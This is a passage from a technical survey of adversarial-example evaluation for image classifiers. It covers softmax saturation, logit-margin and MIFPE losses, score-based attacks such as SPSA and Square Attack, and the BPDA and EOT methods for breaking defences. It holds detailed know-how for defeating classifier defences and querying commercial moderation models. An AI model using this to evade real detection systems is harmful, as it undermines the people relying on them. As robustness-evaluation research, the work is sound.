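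The untargeted objective has a different flat spot. Its gradient with respect to the features is f − μ_y, which is zero at the centre μ_y, the point training pulls the features towards. Close to the centre, the attack pushes the features further in whatever direction they are already off, which may not lead to an error. For example, features at 3μ_y have a loss of 200, but μ_y is still the nearest centre. The margin between two squared distances avoids this problem because its gradient in feature space is the same everywhere.

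The Carlini–Wagner attack's results also suggested that the defence was weak. The average L2 perturbation needed for an untargeted error was 0.17 with this defence, 0.07 with ordinary training and at least 0.63 with adversarial training. By this measure, the defence was much closer to ordinary training than to adversarial training.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) includes this defence among the thirteen it circumvents, nearly all of which had already faced adaptive attacks. The paper lists it as an example of two lessons, the value of choosing an objective that simplifies the attack and of trying more than one way to optimise that objective. Both lessons apply with or without a softmax.

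GAIRAT (geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training) is a less certain case. It gives more weight to training images closer to the decision boundary. When a 2021 re-evaluation multiplied the logits by a positive constant before computing the cross-entropy, accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 fell from 55% to 44%.

Two opposite effects could explain the fall. Multiplying the logits by a constant below 1 reduces saturation, while a constant above 1 increases it but concentrates the gradient on the strongest rival. Suppose the true class has a logit of 2, one rival has 1 and eight others have 0. The strongest rival has only 25% of the weight in the cross-entropy gradient. Multiplying the logits by 10 raises its share to more than 99.9%, and the true class's lead of 10 is still too small for rounding to matter.

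The second effect seems more likely for GAIRAT. Its training does little to increase margins that are already large, so there is less reason to expect saturation. The success of a logit-scaling attack therefore doesn't show that the original logits were too big.

### Ballot readers with no defence

Saturation can stop an attack even on an undefended network. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained six binary classifiers to decide from a 40 × 50 pixel image whether a voter had filled in the bubble beside a candidate's name. One greyscale dataset contains 42,679 clearly blank or clearly filled bubbles, and the other adds 423,703 artificial borderline marks.

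The researchers first looked for zero gradients, using PGD with a budget of 0.031. They took 500 filled and 500 blank bubbles that each network classified correctly. On a ResNet-20 trained on clear bubbles only, all 1,000 images had a gradient of exactly zero at the first step. On SimpleCNN, a small convolutional network, all 500 filled bubbles had a zero gradient at the first step, but none of the blank ones did. A linear classifier had no zero gradients on these images.

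They then ran APGD, Croce and Hein's version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, on two objectives, cross-entropy and the logit margin. The margin is the numerator of DLR, and they used it alone because DLR's denominator needs a third logit, which a two-class network doesn't have. Each table cell gives accuracy under the cross-entropy attack, then under the margin attack. In the last column, the perturbation limit is the full pixel range, so the attacker may replace the image with any other.

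| Network and training data | 4/255 | 32/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, with borderline marks | 16.8%, 0% | 64.7%, 0% | 64.4%, 0% |
| ResNet-20, clear bubbles only | 100%, 100% | 100%, 92.1% | 100%, 0% |
| SimpleCNN, with borderline marks | 100%, 100% | 49.8%, 0% | 50.0%, 0% |
| SimpleCNN, clear bubbles only | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 50.0%, 0% |
| VGG-16, with borderline marks | 100%, 100% | 2.0%, 2.3% | 45.3%, 0% |
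| Twins, with borderline marks | 24.3%, 1.1% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |

This is the clearest evidence that numerical error can make an attack fail. In exact arithmetic, sign-based attacks on two classes would take the same steps on both objectives, so numerical error must have caused a difference as large as 64.4% against 0%.

The SimpleCNN results closely match the gradient counts. When the training data included borderline marks, 498 of the 500 filled bubbles had a zero gradient at the first step, and the cross-entropy attack left 49.8% of the 1,000 images correctly classified at 32/255. The attack seems to have fooled the network on the blank bubbles but never changed most of the filled ones.

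The results for the ResNet-20 trained with borderline marks are harder to explain. Only 179 of its 1,000 images had a zero gradient at the first step, but 64.4% survived the attack when the budget covered the full pixel range. Accuracy rose from 16.8% to 64.7% as the budget grew from 4/255 to 16/255, even though a larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does. Larger budgets usually come with larger steps, so the attack may have moved from regions with a usable gradient into saturated ones.

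Mahmood and colleagues worked through two borderline marks on a ResNet-20 by hand. The mark with a zero gradient had logits of 49.2 and −48.6, a gap of 97.8, while the mark with a nonzero gradient had logits of 18.5 and −18.1, a gap of 36.6. When the gap is between 87 and 104, as it was for the first mark, float32 can still store the other class's probability, but with reduced precision. The zero gradient therefore means that the hardware or software replaced that probability with zero.

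At a gap of 36.6, float32 has already rounded the true class's term to zero. That was enough to send the attack the wrong way in the toy classifier, but it probably does less harm here. The two logits in each pair are almost exact opposites, so a step that raises one is likely to lower the other. The attack can keep working with only the rival's term until that reaches zero too.

The networks in the ballot study had only ordinary training, and the researchers believe they are the first to observe gradient masking without a defence. However, the 2020 study of first-order attack methods had already found computed losses near zero on ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 networks. The ballot researchers also attribute the problem mainly to their three convolutional models, but Twins, a vision transformer, shows a 23-point gap at the smallest budget.

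PyTorch can make the problem worse by using TF32, a faster format with fewer significant bits, for convolutions. Mahmood and colleagues didn't test float64, which should help with the zero gradients because it can store much smaller probabilities.

### Losses that rescale themselves

An evaluator who doesn't know the scale of the logits can let the attack work it out. In 2023 Yunrui Yu and Cheng-zhong Xu proposed the MIFPE loss, short for "minimize the impact of floating-point errors":

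L = CE(T·z / Δ, y), with Δ = z_(1) − z_(2) and T = 1

Here z_(1) and z_(2) are the largest and second-largest logits. The attack recalculates Δ at every step, so the rescaled logit margin is always 1 while the classifier's prediction is correct. It treats Δ as a constant when computing the gradient. In the toy classifier, the rescaling divides the logits by s at the starting point.

The choice of T = 1 came from experiments. T-MIFPE, the theoretical version that Yu and colleagues added, chooses T at each step to keep the main part of the gradient as large as possible compared with the rounding error. While the label is still correct, the best value t satisfies

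t = Δ · B(B − 1) / (−S)

where B = Σ_j exp(c(z_j − z_(1))), S = Σ_j (z_j − z_(1)) exp(c(z_j − z_(1))) and c = t/Δ. Both B and S depend on t, so the attack has to solve the equation numerically. After the label changes, a different rule sets t as high as it can without making the true class's exponential underflow, and never below 1.

Yu and colleagues compared the losses on 30 networks, nearly all adversarially trained. They used the same 100-step PGD with momentum for every loss, and included GAMA-PGD for comparison. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, when each attack replaces PGD on the cross-entropy. Negative numbers mean a stronger attack. The averages use the accuracies in the paper's results table.

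| Networks | Margin | DLR | GAMA-PGD | MIFPE | T-MIFPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L∞ (5) | +0.16 | +0.53 | +0.41 | −0.09 | −0.12 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞, without Atzmon's (14) | −1.14 | −0.81 | −2.01 | −2.17 | −2.21 |
| Atzmon's CIFAR-10 network (1) | −39.05 | −34.02 | +0.57 | −38.97 | −39.00 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ (3) | −0.71 | −0.35 | −2.04 | −1.93 | −1.99 |
| ImageNet, L∞ (2) | −1.04 | −0.63 | −3.09 | −2.88 | −2.83 |
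| CIFAR-10, L2 (5) | −0.24 | −0.21 | +6.10 | −0.60 | −0.60 |

The margin was a weaker objective than the cross-entropy on 12 of the 30 networks, including all five on MNIST. The largest of these differences was 0.97 points, on two CIFAR-10 networks. One was trained with MMA, which tries to increase each image's distance from the decision boundary, and the other with YOPO, a faster form of adversarial training. Replacing the cross-entropy with the margin everywhere would have avoided the large error on Atzmon's network but introduced small ones elsewhere.

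T-MIFPE was stronger than the margin loss on every network except Atzmon's, where it was 0.05 points weaker. It also came close to AutoAttack on most CIFAR-10 networks with far fewer steps. On one, it left 65.95% accuracy, compared with 65.87% for AutoAttack, which uses at least 4,900 steps. However, the theory behind T-MIFPE added little to MIFPE. It never improved the attack by more than 0.2 points, and T-MIFPE was slightly weaker than MIFPE on both ImageNet networks.

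Some of the published entries look wrong. For the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, the table gives 93.06% accuracy under the cross-entropy and 93.08% under MIFPE, but lists the improvement as 0.18 points. Three other columns confirm the 93.06%, so the MIFPE figure should probably be 92.88%, and the T-MIFPE figure 92.87% instead of 93.07%. These corrections would change the MNIST averages to −0.13 and −0.16.

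The AutoAttack result for an ImageNet ResNet-18 is also doubtful. The reported accuracy under attack is 18.95%, the same as for a CIFAR-100 ResNet-18 two rows earlier, while GAMA-PGD and both MIFPE losses left accuracy between 25.5% and 25.8%. On the other ImageNet network, AutoAttack left accuracy less than one percentage point lower than those three did, so the 18.95% is probably a copying error.

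Yu and colleagues also say that T-MIFPE improved on GAMA-PGD on every model, but their results show GAMA-PGD ahead on four models, two trained on CIFAR-100 and two on ImageNet.

### Rounding error or a better direction?

Yu and colleagues interpret the consistent improvement over cross-entropy as evidence that rounding error is a core weakness of that loss. This is convincing for Atzmon's network, but on the others T-MIFPE typically gained one to three points and never as many as four. A better mix of rival classes could explain gains of that size.

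In their own example of an attack in progress, rescaling the logits substantially changes the attack's direction even though there is almost no rounding error to remove. The example has ten logits, the largest being 3.8 for the true class and 3.6 for the strongest rival. The true class has a probability of about 0.43, so the softmax is far from saturated and float32 computes the gradient accurately. Dividing the logits by the 0.2 gap between the top two makes them all five times larger, which raises the strongest rival's share of the gradient from 62% to 99.6%.

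The results for the margin loss also suggest that T-MIFPE's advantage comes from more than avoiding saturation. The margin loss has no softmax to saturate, yet T-MIFPE was the stronger attack on a CIFAR-10 network trained with a fast form of adversarial training. T-MIFPE left 43.57% accuracy, compared with 45.81% for the margin loss and 45.75% for cross-entropy. Yu and colleagues suggest that the margin loss is weaker because it ignores some of the logits, which would make the gradient's direction the cause rather than rounding error.

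MIFPE may do well because its direction adapts as the attack proceeds. When the true class is far ahead, dividing the logits by the large gap Δ spreads the weight over several rival classes. When Δ is below 1, the division enlarges the logits and puts nearly all the weight on the strongest rival. MIFPE's direction is therefore close to that of the margin loss only when the attack is near the decision boundary.

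The robustness of some networks is also still overestimated after rescaling. On the CIFAR-10 network with MMA training, T-MIFPE lowered robust accuracy to 47.05%, 0.64 points below the cross-entropy result, but AutoAttack lowered it to 39.76%. On MNIST, T-MIFPE gained at most 0.29 points over cross-entropy, while AutoAttack was up to 3.66 points stronger than T-MIFPE. The scale of the logits doesn't explain why T-MIFPE missed the adversarial examples that AutoAttack found.

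Running the ordinary cross-entropy attack in float64 would help separate the two explanations, because it leaves the rivals' weights unchanged. If accuracy fell to the T-MIFPE level, rounding would be the likely cause. If it stayed at its float32 level, the gain would have to come from the new direction. Yu and colleagues don't vary the precision in any of their experiments. Atzmon's network might also need the corrected cross-entropy formula of Barron and colleagues if its margins are too large for float64 alone.

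## SPSA and other attacks that use only the model's scores

Some attackers can't backpropagate through the model they want to fool, either because its weights are private, as they usually are when a company sells predictions over the internet, or because a defence contains steps that have no useful gradient. They can still submit inputs and estimate the gradient from how the scores change. Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), which James Spall published in 1992 as a general optimisation method, does this by changing every input value at once. Uesato and colleagues turned it into an adversarial attack in 2018.

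### How SPSA estimates a gradient

Let f be the function that the attacker wants to lower, and let D be the number of input values. Each step of the attack has five parts:

1. Draw n random directions v. Each is a list of D entries that are +1 or −1 with equal probability.
2. For each direction, query the model at x + δv and x − δv, where δ is a small number called the probe size.
3. Subtract the second value of f from the first, divide by 2δ, and multiply the result by v.
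4. Average the n results into one estimate of the gradient.
5. Move x against the estimate and project it back into the perturbation budget.

When δ is small, the number from part 3, before the multiplication by v, is close to the slope of f along v, which is Σ_j v_j g_j for a gradient g. Multiplying the slope by v_i gives the estimate for pixel value i:

v_i Σ_j v_j g_j = g_i + Σ_{j≠i} v_i v_j g_j

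The first term is the correct answer, because v_i² is always 1. The remaining terms are interference from the other pixels. Each product v_i v_j is +1 half the time and −1 half the time, so the interference averages out to zero over many directions.

In the toy classifier, the margin near the starting point is s(1 + x1 − 2x2), and two directions are enough to recover its gradient exactly.

| Direction v | Margin at x + δv | Margin at x − δv | Slope along v | Estimate |
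|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | s(1 − δ) | s(1 + δ) | −s | (−s, −s) |
| (1, −1) | s(1 + 3δ) | s(1 − 3δ) | 3s | (3s, −3s) |

The average of the two estimates is (s, −2s), the same gradient that backpropagation gives. Half the time, though, two random directions lie on the same line and the second adds no information. A plain step against the estimate from (1, 1) alone still lowers the margin, though slowly, by increasing both coordinates of the input. On a linear function, a plain step based on a single direction never raises the margin.

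Uesato and colleagues start from a random perturbation within the budget and use Adam for the update instead of a plain step.

### Noise and queries

Changing all the pixels at once makes the estimate noisy. The other pixels add a variance of Σ_{j≠i} g_j² to a single estimate of g_i, and averaging over n directions divides this variance by n. If every entry of the gradient has the same size, the typical error in an entry is √((D − 1)/n) times that size.

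A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so with 8,192 directions the typical error in a gradient entry is 0.61 times the size of the entry. An ImageNet image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and with the same number of directions the error rises to 4.3 times the entry. The table applies this calculation to the settings of three papers. The last column gives the share of gradient entries whose estimated sign would be right if all entries were the same size. The query counts assume the "batch size" in each paper is the number of directions, as in Uesato and colleagues' published algorithm.

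| Test | Directions per step | Maximum steps | Maximum queries per image | Signs right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 8,192 | 100 | 1,638,400 | 95% |
| Uesato and colleagues, ImageNet | 8,192 | 100 | 1,638,400 | 59% |
| Zoran and colleagues, ImageNet | 4,096 | 100 | 819,200 | 57% |
| Kanai and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 2,048 | 10 | 40,960 | 79% |

*Towards Robust Image Classification Using Sequential Attention Models* (Zoran, Chrzanowski and colleagues, 2019) is the second paper, and *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness* (Kanai, Yamada and colleagues, 2020) is the third. Kanai's group reduced the settings because the original ones took too much computing. Uesato's group stopped an attack once the margin fell below −5, so few runs reached the maximum number of steps, and many finished within ten.

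*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* points out that SPSA needs two queries for an estimate whatever the size of the input, while ordinary finite differences, which change one value at a time, need 2D queries for an input with D values. But SPSA's two-query estimate is much less accurate. On CIFAR-10, ordinary finite differences find the whole gradient in 6,144 queries with no interference between pixels. SPSA with 8,192 directions uses 16,384 queries per step and still gets the sign wrong for about one gradient component in twenty. SPSA saves queries only when the image is large or a rough direction is good enough.

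A rough direction is often good enough against undefended networks. Uesato and colleagues attacked an ImageNet ResNet-50 that was 75% accurate on clean images, with only 256 directions per step and up to 300 steps. By the formula above, the error in each entry would be about 24 times the entry, yet the attack reduced accuracy to 29%. Each step draws new directions, so the errors partly cancel over a run while the correct terms add up.

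### What the probe size does

Uesato and colleagues used δ = 0.01, probably for pixel values between 0 and 1, although they give their budgets on the 0–255 scale. Their step size was also 0.01, and on the 0–255 scale a hundred such steps would move a pixel by only about 1, far less than their CIFAR-10 budget of 8. If δ is measured on the 0–1 scale, it equals about 2.55 on the 0–255 scale, which is roughly a third of the CIFAR-10 budget and slightly more than their ImageNet budget of 2. The ImageNet probes would then leave the permitted region, which does no harm because only the final image has to stay inside it.

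If the probe size δ is too small, rounding can distort the estimated slope. In float32, neighbouring numbers around 20 are about 2 × 10⁻⁶ apart. This rounding changes the estimate by about 0.0001 when δ = 0.01, but can change it by about 1 when δ = 10⁻⁶. If δ is too large, the attack measures the average slope over a long distance, which may be a poor estimate of the slope at x.

That averaging helps when the function has small steps. JPEG compression rounds numbers, so its output stays constant under a tiny change to the image and jumps under a larger one. The derivative is zero almost everywhere, but a probe that moves every pixel by two or three grey levels crosses many of the jumps and shows the overall trend in the scores. Uesato and colleagues also cite a 2001 proof that SPSA's randomness lets it reach the global minimum under certain conditions, though they add that attacks on neural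 networks don't meet those conditions exactly.

### SPSA on the cross-entropy

The toy classifier at s = 20 shows that SPSA doesn't avoid softmax saturation by itself. Suppose the attacker starts at (0, 0) with δ = 0.01 and uses SPSA to raise the cross-entropy, computed in float32 with the standard formula. The margins at the four probe points are 19.8, 20.2, 20.6 and 19.4. All exceed 16.6, so all four losses are exactly zero, and so are the differences between them. The estimated gradient is therefore (0, 0), and the attack stays at its starting point.

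Backpropagation does better here because it computes the rival's term separately, which keeps the gradient nonzero until the gap between the two logits reaches 87 or more. BIM eventually changed the label at s = 20. SPSA uses only the value of the loss, which becomes zero at a gap of 16.6. The loss is already coarse at a gap of 15, where it is only about three times the smallest nonzero value that the standard formula can return.

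With the logit margin as the objective, SPSA estimates the gradient as (20, −40) at s = 20 and (120, −240) at s = 120, and succeeds at both scales. Uesato and colleagues chose this objective because Carlini and Wagner had found logits easier to optimise. Their attack therefore avoids saturation because it uses the margin, and backpropagating the margin would avoid it too on a network whose gradients are otherwise sound.

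A larger probe can also make the cross-entropy usable. With δ = 0.1, the probe at (−0.1, 0.1) has a margin of 14 and a loss of about 8 × 10⁻⁷, while the opposite probe still has a loss of zero, so the difference points the attack in the right direction. On an image, though, a probe large enough to do this could be many times the perturbation budget. Barron and colleagues' corrected formula is more dependable. At s = 20 and δ = 0.01, it keeps the tiny losses distinct, and SPSA then estimates a gradient of about (−4.5, 8.6) × 10⁻⁸, whose direction is nearly correct.

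The name "SPSA" in a results table therefore doesn't tell the reader which objective the attack used. The CleverHans library includes the implementation by Uesato and colleagues. In *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2018) list its settings as the budget, the number of steps, the step size and the probe size, but don't mention the objective. Zoran and colleagues write f for "the model to be evaluated" without naming a loss. *DeepProv* (2025) mistakenly describes SPSA as using common attacks to set up a substitute for the true adversarial risk, which is how Uesato and colleagues describe robustness tests in general.

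An evaluator can find out whether the installed version uses the margin or the cross-entropy by reading its code, or by running the attack twice, the second time with every logit multiplied by 100. The two runs should give nearly the same results if the attack uses the margin with Adam as the optimiser, but the second should be much weaker if it uses the cross-entropy.

### Recovering logits from probabilities

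Many commercial services return probabilities instead of logits. Bhagoji, He and colleagues show in *Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks using Efficient Query Mechanisms* that an attacker can still attack the margin by subtracting the logarithms of two probabilities, which gives the difference between the two logits. An untargeted attack needs only the probabilities of the two most likely classes.

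Rounding in the true class's probability hardly affects the margin. In the toy classifier at s = 20, float32 rounds p_1 to 1, so its logarithm is 0, but stores p_2 accurately as 2.06 × 10⁻⁹, whose logarithm is −20. The attacker subtracts the logarithms and gets the correct margin of 20, even though the cross-entropy is exactly zero. This no longer works at s = 120, because p_2 rounds to zero.

How far the method reaches depends on what the service returns.

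| Output of the model | Largest margin the attacker can recover |
|---|---|
| Logits | No limit in practice |
| All probabilities in float32 | 87, or about 104 if tiny numbers are kept |
| All probabilities, to six decimal places | 14.5 |
| All probabilities, to four decimal places | 9.9 |
| The predicted label only | None |

The practical limits are lower for SPSA because it needs to detect a difference between two nearby points. If a service gives four decimal places, the smallest nonzero probabilities it can return are 0.0001 and 0.0002, and the recovered margin differs by 0.69 between them. A probe that causes a smaller change in the margin may appear to have no effect.

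If the service returns only the top probability, the attacker can calculate log(p_y / (1 − p_y)), which is the lead M over all the other classes taken together. In float32 this works only until p_y rounds to 1, which happens at a lead of about 16.6.

### What the 2018 tests found

Uesato and colleagues tested four recent defences and one adversarially trained network to see whether the original evaluations had missed adversarial examples. They used SPSA only where backpropagation was impossible or impractical, and to double-check the adversarially trained network. Perturbation budgets are on the 0–255 scale.

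| Defence | Data, budget | Accuracy under the earlier type of attack | Attack they added | Accuracy under it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | ImageNet, 2 | 15% | SPSA | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 8 | 75% | SPSA | Below 10% |
| High-level Guided Denoiser | ImageNet, 2 | 75% | PGD through the whole system | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 2 | 36% | Gradient descent on the average margin | Below 1% |
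| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8 | 47% | SPSA | 51% |

JPEG compression was meant to remove the perturbation before the image reached the classifier. The earlier tests built adversarial examples on the undefended classifier and then compressed them. This avoided the need for a gradient through the compression step, but the examples were not optimized to survive it. SPSA queried the classifier with the compression in place.

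PixelDefend uses a generative model to make each image more like the model's training images. Backpropagating through this long optimisation makes the gradient vanish, and the strongest previous attack was FGSM on the undefended network. SPSA needed only the final scores. Each query had to run the entire purification, so the figure comes from 100 images instead of the usual 1,000, and a single image changes it by one percentage point. Uesato's group attacked a version of PixelDefend that uses gradient descent instead of the original pixel-by-pixel search. They caution that implementations differ and that a longer run might find more adversarial examples.

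The Denoiser, a neural network that cleans the image before classification, won the defence contest at NIPS 2017. It had usable gradients, but its original "white-box" test used examples built on the undefended classifier, without the denoiser. Ordinary PGD on the two networks combined reduced accuracy from 75% to 0%. Because PGD uses gradients, this result is no evidence for SPSA, although the paper often appears in discussions of gradient-free attacks. The second-placed defence resized and padded images at random. Each gradient was correct for one random choice, and averaging over many choices gave a direction that worked for most of them.

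PixelDefend's generative model can also act as a detector by flagging images to which it assigns low probability. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of clean images, it caught 99.7% of ordinary PGD examples. Uesato and colleagues then changed only the objective, still using PGD with backpropagation but on the margin plus a penalty for unlikely images, and the detector caught none of the resulting examples.

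None of these five cases involved a saturated softmax. SPSA succeeded against the first two defences because it didn't have to backpropagate through the processing in front of the classifier. PGD would have had to do so whether it used the margin or the cross-entropy. The results show that changing how an attack gets its direction can matter a great deal, separately from the choice of objective.

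### When SPSA is weaker than PGD

The adversarially trained network was four points more accurate under SPSA than under PGD, and SPSA fooled it on only 0.2% of images where PGD had failed. Uesato and colleagues take this as evidence, though "far from conclusive", that PGD is close to the best possible attack on such networks. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports a similar check with 8,192 directions and 40 steps. Accuracy was 64.9% under SPSA and 61.1% under PGD, and the two attacks reached similar margins on most images.

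A check like this is useful only if SPSA is strong enough to find adversarial examples when they exist. It probably wasn't strong enough in the experiments of Zoran and colleagues, who ran targeted attacks with a budget of 16/255 on adversarially trained ImageNet networks. On one of these, an existing model they call DENOISE, 100 steps of PGD reached the target class 27.4% of the time and reduced accuracy from 66.0% to 45.8%. SPSA, also with 100 steps, reached the target 1.9% of the time and left 63.7% accuracy on a sample of 1,000 images.

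Zoran and colleagues' weak SPSA result is little evidence for or against gradient masking, although they read it as further evidence against masking. Their attack used only the signs of the estimated gradient. If all the gradient's entries had equal size, an estimate from 4,096 directions would get about 57% of the signs right, and each step would lower a linear objective by about 13% as much as a step along the true signs. An attack that weak would also have failed against many networks whose gradients were masked.

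### NES, ZOO and Square Attack

Natural evolution strategies (NES) are almost the same method as SPSA, except that the entries of each direction come from a normal distribution instead of being +1 or −1. The difference hardly matters for images. If all D entries of the gradient have size a, a single estimate of one entry has variance (D − 1)a² with SPSA and (D + 1)a² with NES. On CIFAR-10, where D = 3,072, these are 3,071a² and 3,073a².

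Zeroth-order optimisation (ZOO) changes one pixel value at a time, estimates the slope for that value and updates it with Adam. Other pixels don't interfere with its estimates, but each pair of queries improves only a single value. Uesato and colleagues compared the three attacks on 100 ImageNet images. The figures are the accuracies that remained after at most 300 steps with a budget of 2/255.

| Estimates per step | SPSA | NES | ZOO |
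|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 29% | 30% | 72% |
| 512 | 21% | 22% | 69% |
| 2,048 | 2% | 2% | 43% |
| 8,192 | 0% | 0% | 10% |

SPSA and NES never differ by more than one image. The comparison is somewhat unfair to ZOO, because Uesato's group left out the techniques ZOO's inventors used to make it practical on ImageNet. Even so, ZOO needs many queries per image, which Bhagoji and colleagues put at about 1.5 million on MNIST and 510,000 on CIFAR-10. Their own attack estimates one slope for a whole group of pixels at a time and needs around 8,000 queries when run for many steps. A single-step version using around 200 queries per image fooled content-moderation models run by the company Clarifai on 95.2% of the images they chose. In their tests, SPSA succeeded less often and needed larger perturbations.

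Square Attack changes a square patch of the image at random, keeps the change if the objective falls and otherwise tries another patch, without estimating a gradient. Kanai and colleagues used it alongside SPSA because SPSA still approximates a gradient and could suffer from whatever distorts the real one. Square Attack also needed fewer queries than NES in tests from 2026 with a budget of 0.05 on the 0–1 scale. It fooled an undefended ImageNet ResNet-50 on every image with an average of 74 queries, while NES needed 1,406 and succeeded on 99.3%.

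The untargeted version of Square Attack uses a margin objective and, like SPSA, depends on that choice. When cross-entropy saturates, every candidate that leaves M above 16.6 has zero loss. The search then rejects or accepts all of these candidates, depending on how it handles ties, and the queries give no information about which candidate is better. Square Attack still has a better chance than SPSA of finding an adversarial example, because its proposals can use the whole perturbation budget at once and may directly cause a misclassification.

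### A defence that falsifies the scores

All these attacks rely on receiving the model's true scores. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) proposes a defence that alters them. For each query, the system multiplies all the logits by a random positive number and returns the result. The predicted label never changes, so ordinary accuracy stays the same.

In the toy classifier at s = 1, the probes at (0.01, 0.01) and (−0.01, −0.01) have margins of 0.99 and 1.01, so SPSA should find a slope of −1. If the defence multiplies the first margin by 8 and the second by 2, the attacker sees 7.92 and 2.02 and calculates a slope of 295. With the multiplier k uniform between 0.5 and 10, the attacker would have to repeat this pair of queries about 1,400 times before the average error was as small as the slope.

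Dashtbani and colleagues tested five score-based attacks with up to 10,000 queries per image and a budget of 0.05. Besides NES and Square Attack, described above, they used Bandit, which reuses information from earlier steps and neighbouring pixels, SignHunter, which estimates only the signs of the gradient, and ZO-signSGD, which steps along the sign of an estimated gradient. The table gives success rates without the defence and then with it at k between 0.5 and 1,000.

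| Attack | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| NES | 99.5%, 73.0% | 99.3%, 56.9% |
| Bandit | 100%, 1.6% | 99.6%, 27.5% |
| Square Attack | 100%, 43.1% | 100%, 48.5% |
| SignHunter | 100%, 17.9% | 100%, 21.4% |
| ZO-signSGD | 94.6%, 65.4% | 79.2%, 48.5% |

Small differences in these figures mean little, because other tables in the paper give Square Attack success rates of 46% and 53% for the same CIFAR-10 network and range of k. The defence also makes the returned confidence less trustworthy, raising the average gap between confidence and accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 2.7 to 4.5 percentage points.

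The attack's success rate against the defended network rises only from 44.5% with a limit of 1,000 queries to 46.2% with 10,000. Dashtbani and colleagues take this as a sign of genuine robustness, but it is more likely that the search gets stuck. One query with a very small k returns a very small margin, and the attack then rejects later candidates whose scores look worse only because k was larger. The defence never changes a label, so every image that fooled the undefended network also fools the defended one, and Square Attack had found such an image every time without the defence.

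The paper includes one adaptive test, in which Square Attack queries each candidate repeatedly and averages the scores. For the widest range of k, the attack's success rate rose from 36% with one query per candidate to 43% with ten and 73% with a hundred. With a hundred queries, it succeeded on about 84% of images against three other randomised defences. Averaging requires many more queries, and Dashtbani and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who can make enough of them could remove the randomness altogether. They also say that the defence has little effect on attacks that use only the predicted label.

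An attacker may not need to average at all. Every logit in a response has the same multiplier, so k cancels in a ratio of two logit differences, such as the one in Croce and Hein's DLR loss. In the toy classifier this ratio is

(z1 − z2) / (z1 − z3)

At the two probe points above, the ratio is 0.4925 and 0.5075 whatever values of k the defence draws, and the slope is −0.75 without any noise. Dashtbani and colleagues assume that the model returns its scaled logits, so the attacker could calculate the ratio.

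The trick needs at least three classes, and it becomes harder if the service returns only probabilities. With k between 0.5 and 1,000, about nine queries in ten would scale a true margin of 1 beyond what float32 probabilities can represent, so the attacker would have to discard those responses and query again. The paper doesn't test an objective of this kind, but it does show how much a tailored attack can matter against AAA, a different defence that falsifies scores and bends the attacker's loss into a wave. Square Attack succeeded against AAA 45.8% of the time, and 81.4% of the time when Dashtbani and colleagues made it reverse direction after ten failed attempts.

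## Where logit-margin attacks fail

An attack on the logit margin doesn't use the softmax, so a saturated softmax can't stop it, but other kinds of gradient masking can. Every attack that backpropagates through the model depends on the Jacobian, the derivatives of the logits with respect to the input, which is the same whether the loss is the margin or the cross-entropy. If the Jacobian is zero, random or misleading, attacks on either loss become less effective.

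### Gradients that disappear before the logits

Suppose a defence rounds both inputs of the toy classifier to the nearest multiple of 0.1. A tiny change to an input doesn't change its rounded value, so the derivative of the rounding step is zero almost everywhere. Backpropagation therefore returns a zero gradient for both objectives, whatever the value of s.

An attacker can get around this by treating the rounding step as if it had a slope of 1. The margin's gradient is then (s, −2s) again, and one sign step of 0.5 changes the label. SPSA on the margin also works with a probe size of 0.1, because each probe reaches the next multiple, but with a probe size of 0.01 every probe rounds back to (0, 0) and the attack never moves.

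In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner distinguish three ways a defence can cause this kind of failure. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because a step is non-differentiable or numerically unstable. Stochastic gradients vary with random choices the defence makes at test time. Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when the defence runs a very long computation. Seven of nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018 relied on at least one of these effects, and the researchers broke six of them completely and the seventh partly.

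Thermometer encoding shatters the gradient by replacing each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The defense's designers searched over these codes for adversarial examples and measured 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 0.031, or 80% with adversarial training.

Athalye and colleagues attacked thermometer encoding with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). BPDA runs the real defence on the forward pass but replaces the non-differentiable step with a smooth approximation on the backward pass. For digit k of l, they used min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1), which rises steadily once the pixel value x passes the threshold k/l. Accuracy fell to 0% without adversarial training and 30% with it. An adversarially trained network without the encoding kept 47%, so adding the encoding weakened the defence.

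Stochastic activation pruning randomly switches off some of a network's neurons each time it classifies an image. As with random resizing and padding, an attacker can overcome this by averaging gradients over many random choices, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). Averaging ten gradients per step reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% at a budget of 0.031.

PixelDefend's long cleaning process makes gradients vanish. BPDA computed gradients as if the process returned its input unchanged, and reduced accuracy from the claimed 46% to 9%, close to the result of Uesato and colleagues' SPSA attack.

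Athalye's group recommends a different remedy for vanishing gradients in general, which is to change variables so that the attack searches only images the cleaning process would leave unchanged. This worked only in theory against Defense-GAN, which replaces each image with a similar one from a generative model. Some of the generator's outputs were adversarial, but the defence's imperfect search for the nearest output altered them. The group then used BPDA, which succeeded on 45% of images.

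The table shows what to expect from each attack without any of these repairs.

| Where the gradient fails | PGD on the cross-entropy | PGD on the margin | SPSA on the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the softmax | Fails | Works | Works |
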